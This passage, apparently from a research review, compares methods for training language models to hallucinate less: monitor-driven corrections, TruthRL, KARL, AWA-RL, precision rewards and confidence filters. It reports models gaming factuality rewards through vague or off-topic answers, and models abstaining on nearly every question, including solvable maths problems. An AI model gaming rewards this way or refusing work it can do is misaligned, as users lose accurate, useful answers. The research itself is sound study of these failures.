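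The in-context part is the largest, and it consists of errors that the model never makes because earlier text has changed. If the model invents a person early in an answer, it will often then invent a career for them, and an early retraction can prevent this. Prasad and colleagues suggest that seeing corrections may also make the model more careful about facts in general. Shorter answers explain only a small part of the fall in unsupported claims. The model makes about 59 claims per answer instead of 63. At an unchanged error rate, dropping four claims would remove only about one unsupported claim, but the actual fall was 6.2.

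Inserted text can also make an answer worse. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model first corrected one of its own errors about the facts of the case, then wrongly claimed that it was not familiar with any case of that name. For the rest of the answer, it kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. The researchers found that about 3% of answers derailed in this way. They expect a more capable model, trained with interventions already in its text, to avoid this.

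### The system with parts removed

Prasad and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the system. The table shows each part in percentage points of the base model's unsupported claims.

| Version | Policy | In-context | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with monitor, interventions inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, interventions only recorded | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, interventions inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
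| The same, with best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

Best-of-N sampling adds little for the trained model but helps the base model more. With one intervention per flagged claim, the base model fixed or correctly retracted 17% of the false claims that the monitor caught. Using the probes to choose from 256 candidates raised this to 34%. The trained model reached 52% with a single attempt, so training improved the interventions more than a 256-fold increase in sampling did.

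The second row has no in-context part because the model never sees the interventions. Its direct part is larger than those in the rows below because the untouched answers contain more errors to resolve. The monitor catches 9.6 unsupported claims per answer in this version, compared with 5.4 when insertion has already prevented some. A reader would benefit from the 21 points only if the corrections appeared alongside the answer.

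The base model with a monitor achieves the same total without any training. Inserting its own interventions cuts its unsupported claims by 26%, even though most of them fail to resolve the claim they address. (The researchers' plain-language account gives 24.9%, but the paper's detailed results give 25.9%.) Most of the in-context reduction therefore comes from interrupting the answer at doubtful points, which requires a monitor but no change to the weights.

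The same table also shows how much training adds to a system that already has a monitor. With interventions inserted and no best-of-N sampling, training raises the total reduction from 31% to 57%. Of these roughly 25 points, 10 are the policy reduction. The other 15 come from stronger in-context effects and better interventions, which depend on the changed weights but disappear without the monitor. Dividing the total in a different order would therefore credit training with more than 10 points, although only 10 would still remain without the monitor.

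### When the change appeared during training

The researchers tested the model at several points in its 360 training steps, with interventions recorded but not applied. The last two columns give the share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed or properly retracted, with one intervention per claim.

| Training step | Unsupported claims per answer | Policy reduction | Fixed | Correctly retracted |
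|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.53 | 0% | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 17.53 | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| 120 | 17.15 | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| 180 | 16.45 | 6% | 12% | 32% |
| 240 | 16.06 | 8% | 14% | 39% |
| 300 | 15.56 | 11% | 13% | 43% |
| 360 | 15.78 | 10% | 16% | 36% |

After 60 steps, the model was much more likely to retract a flagged claim, but its ordinary answers contained exactly as many unsupported claims as before. The penalty on retractions then shifted the model towards corrections, and unsupported claims in ordinary answers began to fall. Perhaps practice at correcting carries over to ordinary answers better than practice at retracting, because it requires the model to identify which details it can get right. Alternatively, any carry-over may need more than 60 steps. Rewarding only retractions for the full 360 steps could distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers report no such run.

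The policy reduction was 11% at step 300 and 10% at step 360, a difference small enough to be noise. There is no sign that running the same training somewhat longer would have brought it close to 58%.

### What changed in the trained model's answers

A 10% fall in unsupported claims could come from greater knowledge, from making fewer claims overall, or from more caution about the claims the model is likely to get wrong. New knowledge is the least likely explanation, because the reward reflects how well an intervention scored but doesn't supply the missing fact, and the test questions were new. The trained model scored 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 69.2% for the base model. Its scores on nine other standard benchmarks moved by one point or less.

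The results also do not fit a general reluctance to make claims. If training had made the model 10% less likely to make any claim, it would have made about six fewer claims per answer, but Prasad and colleagues counted 63.4 after training and 63.6 before. The share of claims that were unsupported fell from 27.6% to 24.9%, so the trained model replaced some unsupported claims with others that Gemini did not label unsupported.

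Selective caution would produce this pattern. But a vague claim counts the same as a precise one, so the number of claims doesn't measure how much detail readers lost. Gemini's searches may also have failed to settle some of the new claims, and such claims do not count as hallucinations here. To check overall quality, the researchers had Gemini compare the two models' answers to the 999 questions on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, without knowing which model wrote which. It preferred the trained model's answer 508 times and the base model's 491 times. A large loss of detail would probably have shown up in that comparison, though a small one might not.

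The trained model is much worse at telling true claims from false ones in its interventions than in its ordinary answers. When the monitor flagged a true claim by mistake, the base model stood by the claim 37% of the time. That rate fell to about 5% by step 60 and to almost zero by the end of training, because the reward never favors standing by a claim. The trained model has learned to correct or retract whatever the monitor flags, so the claims it challenges depend only on the monitor. With 88% of flags correct, the model loses about one true claim per answer, and it would lose more with a less accurate monitor.

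## Experiments that reward caution directly

RLFR rewarded only corrections and retractions, so the 10% improvement in the model's ordinary answers was a side effect. Other researchers have trained the ordinary answers directly. An early method, R-Tuning (2023), took questions a model was unsure about, replaced the correct answers with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

### TruthRL

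In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward instead of examples. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the penalty reward with λ = 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. They trained the models with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions.

The paper's headline result is that wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions, but in that test the model received retrieved documents with each question. The test without documents is the relevant one here, and in it wrong answers fell slightly more. The table gives the results for Llama, as percentages of all questions except in the last column.

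| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 | 71% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 | 60% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 | 57% |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 30% |

TruthRL raised abstentions by 29.6 points, while wrong answers fell by 28.2 points and right answers by only 1.4. The extra abstentions were therefore almost entirely on questions the model would have got wrong. If they had been spread randomly across the questions it used to answer, right answers would have fallen by about 14 points.

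The downside was larger for Qwen. Its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%, and it abstained on two-thirds of the questions.

Fine-tuning on correct answers made hallucination much worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce answers it does not know also learns to go beyond its knowledge elsewhere. Their version of R-Tuning removed some wrong answers but almost three times as many right ones, and the remaining answers were less reliable than the base model's. The reward that treats abstentions like wrong answers stopped the model from abstaining at all.

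The base model already abstained on 15% of questions, so the prompt probably offered that option. TruthRL passes a test that removes the documents, but if the prompt did offer abstention, nobody knows how TruthRL would do without that option.

### Paying for abstention, or charging for it

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns s, answering is the better choice when q − (1 − q) > s, or

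q > (1 + s) / 2

They trained Llama with three values of s and tested it on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if q exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. Chow's rule predicts that the second step will lose more right answers than wrong ones, because the model should now be declining questions it has a 50–75% chance of getting right.

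The researchers conclude that a neutral reward works best, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which counts abstentions as zero. The best reward depends on how much a user values an honest "I don't know". If an abstention were worth half as much as a right answer, the model trained with the positive reward would lead by 51.6 points to 49.2.

The grader's quality also matters. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that graded answers during training, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a program can reject a valid answer because of its wording. If it does so often, answering earns less reward on average than abstaining, even on questions the model can answer correctly.

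### TruthRL on other questions

The researchers trained the models only on CRAG but also tested them on Natural Questions (mostly questions about single facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), and MuSiQue (questions that take several steps). The table shows the models' results without documents, before and after training.

| Question set | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
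|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama | 43.9 → 43.8 | 49.2 → 30.9 | 6.9 → 25.3 | 53% → 41% |
| | Qwen | 27.7 → 23.5 | 60.1 → 25.0 | 12.2 → 51.5 | 68% → 52% |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 34.0 → 33.2 | 53.9 → 18.9 | 12.1 → 47.9 | 61% → 36% |
| | Qwen | 24.6 → 22.5 | 60.7 → 12.7 | 14.7 → 64.8 | 71% → 36% |
| MuSiQue | Llama | 10.5 → 8.2 | 64.7 → 16.0 | 24.8 → 75.8 | 86% → 66% |
| | Qwen | 7.9 → 3.6 | 76.7 → 5.3 | 15.4 → 91.1 | 91% → 60% |

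Selective risk fell in all six cases, so the models had learned something about their own knowledge that carries over to new questions. The threshold for answering carried over less well. A model that followed the reward perfectly would be right at least half the time when it answered, but on MuSiQue both models got most of their answers wrong and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

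The researchers also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to see whether training for caution about facts would make them worse at maths. The base model could solve 83% of the problems, but after R-Tuning it abstained on 91%. After TruthRL training, it abstained on 2.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

### KARL

One variant of TruthRL gave the model 1 point for abstaining on questions it couldn't answer. Wei and colleagues identified these questions in advance by sampling 256 answers to each one and checking that none was right. The variant did slightly worse than the version with the plain reward. They attribute this to the list of questions staying fixed while the model's abilities changed during training.

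*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same estimate again at each training step, using the group of responses that GRPO already samples. If at least one response is right, the program treats the question as solvable. Right answers then earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no response is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Training has two stages, to avoid the early shift toward abstaining described above. In the first, half of the questions use the conventional reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which keeps the model answering while it improves. In the second, every question uses the KARL reward. When the researchers used the conventional reward for all first-stage questions, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention because it no longer appeared in any group.

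Gao and colleagues trained the same two models as the TruthRL team, but on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. At test time the models had no documents, and the base model's prompt told it to abstain when uncertain. The researchers also trained both models with TruthRL's reward for comparison. These are the results on held-out Natural Questions:

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
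|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| | Conventional reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 12.6 |
| | TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen | None | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| | Conventional reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 | −26.0 |
| | TruthRL's reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

KARL cut Llama's wrong answers by 70% and gave slightly more right answers than the base model. However, the conventional reward, which trains for accuracy alone, brought Llama to 56.3% right, almost 14 points more than the final KARL model. Part of KARL's improvement over the base model comes from better answering, so comparing it only with the base model hides the right answers it loses through caution.

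Whether KARL beats TruthRL's reward depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes errors. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, KARL scores higher on Llama and lower on Qwen. If it subtracts three times as many, KARL scores lower on both. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score on which KARL comes first in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four question sets). That score strongly favors models that answer, because a model that always abstains gets zero, the same as one that is always wrong.

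KARL's reward has the same tendency. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of getting a question right on each of eight attempts. At least one response will be right in 83% of such groups, and the reward will then penalize abstention, although the model should abstain under Chow's rule at λ = 1. This probably explains why KARL's models give more right answers and more wrong ones than models trained with TruthRL's reward.

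KARL worked well with Llama on unfamiliar material. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%, and abstentions rose from 0.3% to 32.8%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 8.6%, but right answers also fell, by 3.7 points. The effect was weaker on ARC-Challenge, which is multiple choice, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 18.0% to 10.9% and Qwen's only from 11.1% to 10.5%.

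Rewarding caution only on trivia questions also made Llama abstain more often on reasoning problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, TruthRL's reward raised abstentions from 2% to 28% and lowered right answers from 64.3% to 53.4%. KARL raised abstentions to 11% and lowered right answers to 62.5%.

### Agents that can search

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, a language model that can query a search engine, read the results, and search again before it answers. They trained it to search Wikipedia and to reply "not enough information" when it could not find the answer. The model still had the search tool and an instruction permitting refusal at test time, so the results do not pass a strict removal test. They are still useful because the researchers compared training on supervised examples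 with training on rewards, using the same model.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searches written by a larger model. In some versions, they replaced 10–30% of these with examples of refusals. They then applied reinforcement learning to the model trained without refusals, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table averages results over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-step questions.

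| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, no refusals | 53.0 | 47.0 | 0 |
| Examples, 10% refusals | 52.5 | 36.6 | 10.9 |
| Examples, 20% refusals | 51.2 | 35.7 | 13.1 |
| Examples, 30% refusals | 50.5 | 38.8 | 10.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for refusing | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward set for each question | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

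The model learned from examples to refuse mostly when it would otherwise have answered wrongly. When refusals made up 10% of the training data, wrong answers fell by 10.4 points and right answers by half a point. But tripling the share of refusals in the data did not change the refusal rate, so the developer had no control over how often the model refused.

A fixed reward for refusing gives more control, but it can fail badly. When the researchers skipped the search examples and started reinforcement learning from the original model, a reward of 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. In theory, this reward should make refusing worthwhile only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%. Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributed, because it cancels the size of the reward in groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals.

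Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. They first measure p, the share of attempts on which a model trained without refusals gets the question right, and count anything below 5% as 5%. The base reward for refusing is then

1 − p^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers call the "courage" factor. At γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Answering pays when the chance of success exceeds about 25%. The program also lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

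Compared with the fixed reward of 0.2, this method produced almost the same share of wrong answers and raised the share of right answers by 4 percentage points. Taking account of the model's ability in the reward therefore improved how well the model told apart questions it could and couldn't answer, as well as changing how cautious it was. When training started from the original model, the method also kept it from refusing every question. The model answered 45.9% correctly and 29.5% incorrectly, and refused 24.6%.

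### Why long answers get shorter and vaguer

A biography or an explanation contains many claims, so researchers often reward precision, the share of claims that a search supports. A model can raise its precision by telling the reader less. An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 80%. If the model keeps only the five claims it is surest of, and all five are supported, precision rises to 100% but the reader loses 35 supported claims. Vague wording can also raise precision, because "she wrote several novels" counts as much as "she wrote seven novels" and is more likely to be supported.

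A model can also change the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which a model, asked who Leon Wildes was, answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their reward tries to block all three escapes. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, it earns

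F / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × W

The first term is precision, slightly adjusted so that a very short answer cannot get full marks. An answer with one supported claim and no others scores 0.5, and an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third term, W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the one the base model gave, and 0 otherwise. a and b set the weights.

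The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers first fine-tuned it to reason before answering, using the most precise of ten sampled responses to each question as the training example. This shortened the answers, as expected. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then applied reinforcement learning with different weights. The table averages the results over six sets of questions. Its last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

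| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (b = 0.1) | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

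In this experiment, rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, but some of them had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but made the answers even less relevant. The problem is visible only in the last column, where the model with the highest precision is the one the judge liked least.

For their main model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded precision and preference and gave detail zero weight. Unsupported claims fell by 51%, and supported claims rose by 23%. The reduction from RLFR's policy was much smaller, with the total number of claims unchanged. The two tests use different models and questions, but the size of the gap suggests that rewarding the answers themselves works better than relying on a side effect.

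Caution alone cannot explain the extra supported claims. Unlike the base model, the trained model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which may help it recall or select facts. The comparison therefore does not give both models equal computation.

### One error and the reward is zero

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) score each answer as a whole during training, without counting its claims. Their program retrieves passages from web pages collected in advance, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer against them for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

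They argue that this is harder to game, because the model cannot earn partial credit by adding safe statements to an answer that contains an error. But the rule makes every additional claim a risk. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 50 claims only 8% of the time. The model can also reduce the risk by being vague, since a vague answer contradicts very little.

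The main protection is the KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.001, the model could earn reward with very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

After Qwen3-8B was trained on questions that people had asked chatbots, the share of wrong claims in its answers to requests for biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%.

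| | Claims per biography | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| After training | 13.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 |

The number of wrong claims fell by 76%, more than the error rate did, because the total number of claims also fell. (The published error rates differ slightly from the rates these counts give, probably because they average each answer's own rate.) If the model had dropped the same number of claims at random, it would have lost almost five correct ones, but it lost only 0.2. The model learned to shorten its answers selectively, although the counts don't measure whether the remaining claims became vaguer. Its score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers, barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9.

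The error rate depended heavily on the reward. Training the same model with a reward from a general judge of quality raised its error rate on biographies to 80.4%. A reward based on precision lowered the error rate to 51.7%, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2, much as Llama had lost the judge's preference when trained on precision alone. Fine-tuning on the base model's most accurate answers lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

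An answer of "I don't know" also receives the reward, since it contradicts nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They told the models to abstain when uncertain, but the base model rarely did.

| Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4 → 18.0 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 8.4 → 55.2 |
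| GPQA | 48.8 → 44.2 | 50.0 → 28.3 | 1.2 → 27.5 |

The second test required the models to give their best guess on every question. The trained model got 20.6% right on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, about the same as before training. Its knowledge had not changed, so the fall in wrong answers in the first test came from abstention. The training is limited, however, because the model guesses again when the prompt demands it, so its caution on short questions depends partly on the instruction.

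### Labels in the reasoning

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used supervised examples instead of a reward. They had a model reason about a question, checked each step against search results, and marked a step as reliable if enough of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the model's final answer to remove or soften anything based on an unreliable step, without adding new facts. From these examples, the model learned to label its own steps as it reasons and to build its answer from the reliable ones, which the researchers call calibration-aware generation.

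The model writes the labels itself, so no separate monitor runs at test time. The method also needs no extra computation. The reasoning became 3–13% shorter and the answers 56–63% shorter.

On five sets of questions, Qwen3-8B's average precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 62.7% to 72.5%. The researchers report recall instead of raw numbers of claims. Recall is the number of supported claims in an answer divided by the typical number for that kind of question, capped at 100%. It fell from 79.4% to 73.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 79.9% to 78.8% for Qwen3-14B. These drops look small next to the large cut in length, partly because the cap hides some of the lost claims. An answer with twice the typical number of supported claims can lose half of them and still score 100%.

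The labels affect what the model writes. When the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable, answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Training Qwen3-14B on the rewritten answers without labels improved a combined score of precision and recall less than half as much as training with labels did.

Luo and colleagues also trained their models with the two long-answer rewards described above, and their results cast doubt on whether those gains are dependable. Across three sizes of Qwen3, average precision changed by between −0.2 and +2.4 percentage points. On biographies, the one-error reward slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's precision, from 30.7% to 29.6%. Chen, Asai and colleagues had raised the same model's precision on the same kind of question from 23.8% to 54.2%. Differences in training questions, settings or graders could explain the discrepancy. Until someone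 finds the cause, we can't assume that the reward will reproduce the larger gain, which came from one training run.

### Errors removed and correct content lost

The table below compares these methods. It shows results from the test without documents where there is one, and for Llama or the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 where the researchers trained several models. The percentages in brackets are relative changes. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the question sets and graders differ, and the starting point for AWA-RL is a search agent trained without any reward for refusing.

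| Method | What training rewarded or imitated | Errors | Correct content | Aid at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, as re-run by the TruthRL team | Examples of "I don't know" | 44.5 → 39.5% of questions (−11%) | 40.1 → 25.8% (−36%) | No documents; prompt probably allowed abstention |
| TruthRL | 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 44.5 → 16.3% of questions (−63%) | 40.1 → 38.7% (−3%) | No documents; prompt probably allowed abstention |
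| KARL | Abstaining only if every sampled response fails | 55.3 → 16.7% of questions (−70%) | 38.7 → 42.7% (+10%) | No documents; prompt allowed abstention |
| AWA-RL | Refusing, at a rate set for each question | 43.6 → 27.9% of questions (−36%) | 55.2 → 52.9% (−4%) | Wikipedia search; prompt allowed refusal |
| Precision and preference | Supported share of claims, and a judge's preference | 22.1 → 10.8 claims per answer (−51%) | 23.5 → 29.0 claims (+23%) | No monitor; long reasoning that the base model lacked |
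| One-error rule | An answer with no detected contradiction | 21.2 → 5.0 claims per biography (−76%) | 8.8 → 8.6 claims (−2%) | No monitor or search |
| Calibration-aware generation | Examples that keep only reliable steps | 39.8 → 29.2% of claims (−27%) | Capped recall 79.4 → 73.1% (−8%) | No monitor; the model labels its own reasoning |

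## Training the model compared with filtering its answers

All of these methods change the model. A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and withhold its most doubtful answers. Terven and colleagues tried both with one open model, Qwen3-14B, on short factual questions without documents or web search. Training made the model far more cautious, but the model then gave only about half as many right answers. A separately trained checker kept more right answers and let through fewer wrong ones.

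### Two routes from one model

The researchers scored every method with the reward described earlier, which subtracts τ for each answer. At τ = 0.85, for example, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

For the training route, the prompt stated the threshold and told the model to reply "IDK" unless its chance of being right was higher. The researchers ran four variants of reinforcement learning, all with eight responses at a time:

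- A compared the responses in two groups of four and showed each question at a single threshold.
- B compared all eight together, which makes it likelier that a group contains an abstention and so keeps the charge from canceling out.
- C did the same as B but showed each question at three thresholds.
- D used C's prompts but always charged 0.75 for an answer, whatever threshold the prompt stated.

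Each variant was trained three times with different random seeds. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, while the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85, so the models had to respond to thresholds they had not been trained on.

For the filtering route, the original model gave its best short answer to every question. It then reread the question with the proposed answer and judged whether the answer was true. If z is the gap between its scores for the words "True" and "False", the filter estimates the chance that the answer is right as

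p = σ(αz + β)

The researchers fitted α and β on 500 separate questions, so that p would match the share of such answers that were right. The system releases an answer only if p exceeds τ.

The selector replaces this judgment with a trained one. The researchers trained a small set of add-on weights to predict whether an answer is right, using 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions, and then calibrated the result the same way. The selector never writes answers, so removing it leaves the original model unchanged.

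The table gives results per 100 TriviaQA questions, averaged over the two test thresholds and, for trained methods, the three seeds.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained or withheld | Selective risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 | 43% | −0.141 |
| Trained, A | 19.6 | 7.9 | 72.5 | 29% | −0.009 |
| Trained, B | 23.0 | 8.0 | 69.0 | 26% | −0.001 |
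| Trained, C | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 22% | +0.009 |
| Trained, D | 31.9 | 14.4 | 53.7 | 31% | −0.027 |
| Confidence filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 23% | +0.024 |
| Selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 15% | +0.042 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined | 0 |

The untrained model and the trained ones received the same prompt, so the difference between them comes from the weights. Variant C, which scored highest of the four, removed 28 of the 34 wrong answers and 24 of the 45 right ones. Of the answers it gave up, 54% were wrong. That share would have been 43% if it had given up the same number of answers at random and 66% if it had chosen perfectly, so its choices were about halfway between random and perfect. TruthRL removed about as many wrong answers from Llama and lost only 1.4 right ones, although it used a more lenient threshold, different questions and a different grader.

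Variant B and the selector each answer about 31 in 100 questions, so they are easy to compare. B gets 8 of those 31 wrong, while the selector gets 4.5 wrong.

The threshold stated in the prompt also had little effect on the trained models, which had learned a general reluctance to answer. On 200 questions that the researchers repeated at six thresholds, C's coverage fell only from 30% at a threshold of 0.60 to 25% at 0.95, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong throughout. The selector's coverage fell from 46% to 1% and its error rate from 16% to zero. In the main test, D's coverage fell by about as much as C's between the two thresholds (roughly two points), even though D's reward did not depend on the stated threshold.

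The simple filter has its own weakness that the averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.65 it released 40% of its answers, but at 0.85 it released only two out of 2,000, because almost no calibrated score was that high. To test whether the selector had merely benefited from more labels, the researchers used the same 8,000 graded answers to rescale the original model's True/False score. The average reward stayed at 0.024, so the selector must have learned something about right and wrong answers that the original score does not contain.

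### How far these results go

Before testing, Terven and colleagues chose five comparisons and decided to use 99% intervals for them. The selector scored 0.018 more per question than the confidence filter (interval 0.010 to 0.026) and was ahead with every seed. The three comparisons among the trained variants were inconclusive. C beat D by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lost by 0.019 with the third. These runs don't establish whether larger groups, varied thresholds or a matching reward helped.

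The researchers do not conclude that selectors beat reinforcement learning in general, and they say their results do not rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. The trained models practiced on 504 questions, a number the researchers had halved to save time, while the selector learned from 2,000. Even so, each selector run took less than 40 minutes, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement-learning run.

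Grading was another weak point, because a program marked an answer right only if it matched an entry on a list, after ignoring small differences of form. In a later audit, ChatGPT proposed grades for 150 responses and one person reviewed them all. The reviewer found that 40 responses marked wrong were right, and none of the 64 marked right was wrong. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of case, so these figures don't give an overall error rate. Correcting the audited grades barely changed the selector's lead over the filter on TriviaQA, but it could not undo any increase in abstention that such errors had caused during training.

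All the methods did badly on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. Nobody retrained or recalibrated the methods for it. The untrained model got 15 questions in 100 right and 42 wrong. Variant C got about 5 right and 5 wrong, and the selector got 5.4 right and 4.1 wrong. Training removed almost nine-tenths of the wrong answers, but at thresholds of 65% and 85%, a model whose answers are right about half the time still loses reward. Every method scored below zero on average, so always abstaining would have done better. After the audit's corrections, the selector's average was −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so it may not have been worse than always abstaining.

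### Filters against models trained for longer

Zhang and colleagues, whose formula for selective risk separates better answering from better abstention, trained their models on far more responses. For two of their three question sets, each model went through 10,000 questions eight times, giving five responses per question each time, for a total of about 400,000. Each run of the Qwen3-14B experiment used about 12,000. A language model graded the responses, so a valid answer in unexpected words was more likely to be rewarded.

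Each trained model was compared with filters at the same coverage. The strongest filter for the untrained model uses semantic entropy. It samples ten more answers to the question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how much the meanings vary. If all ten agree, the filter accepts the answer. The table averages selective risk over three models and three question sets. UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining as training goes on.

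| Trained method | Its own selective risk | Untrained model with semantic-entropy filter | Model trained only for accuracy, with probe as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

A filter on the untrained model beat two of the training methods but lost to TruthRL. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL's lead came from correcting wrong answers, which a filter cannot do. The untrained model would get 40 questions in 100 wrong if it answered them all. The filter and TruthRL each decline 27 of the 100. The untrained model would have got 23.7 of the filter's 27 wrong, and 23.5 of TruthRL's. TruthRL also turned a net 4.5 wrong answers into right ones, so it ends with 12 wrong answers, compared with 16 for the filter.

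The same pattern holds on average. 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the untrained model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. Two other filters did much worse, with 74.8% for the model's own True/False judgment and 59.5% for the probability it gave to the words of its answer.

The researchers therefore trained models for accuracy alone and then added a filter. With a probe as the filter, this combination had a lower selective risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. All of that average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. On the other two models, TruthRL's selective risk was lower by 0.3 points.

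These results favor the filter for a developer who controls the whole system, but they favor TruthRL for someone who runs only the weights, because the accuracy-trained model answers everything without its filter. The TruthRL model still declines some questions, and it chooses which ones to decline about as well in one attempt as the filter does with ten extra samples. However, its prompt permitted "I don't know", so this was not a strict removal test either.

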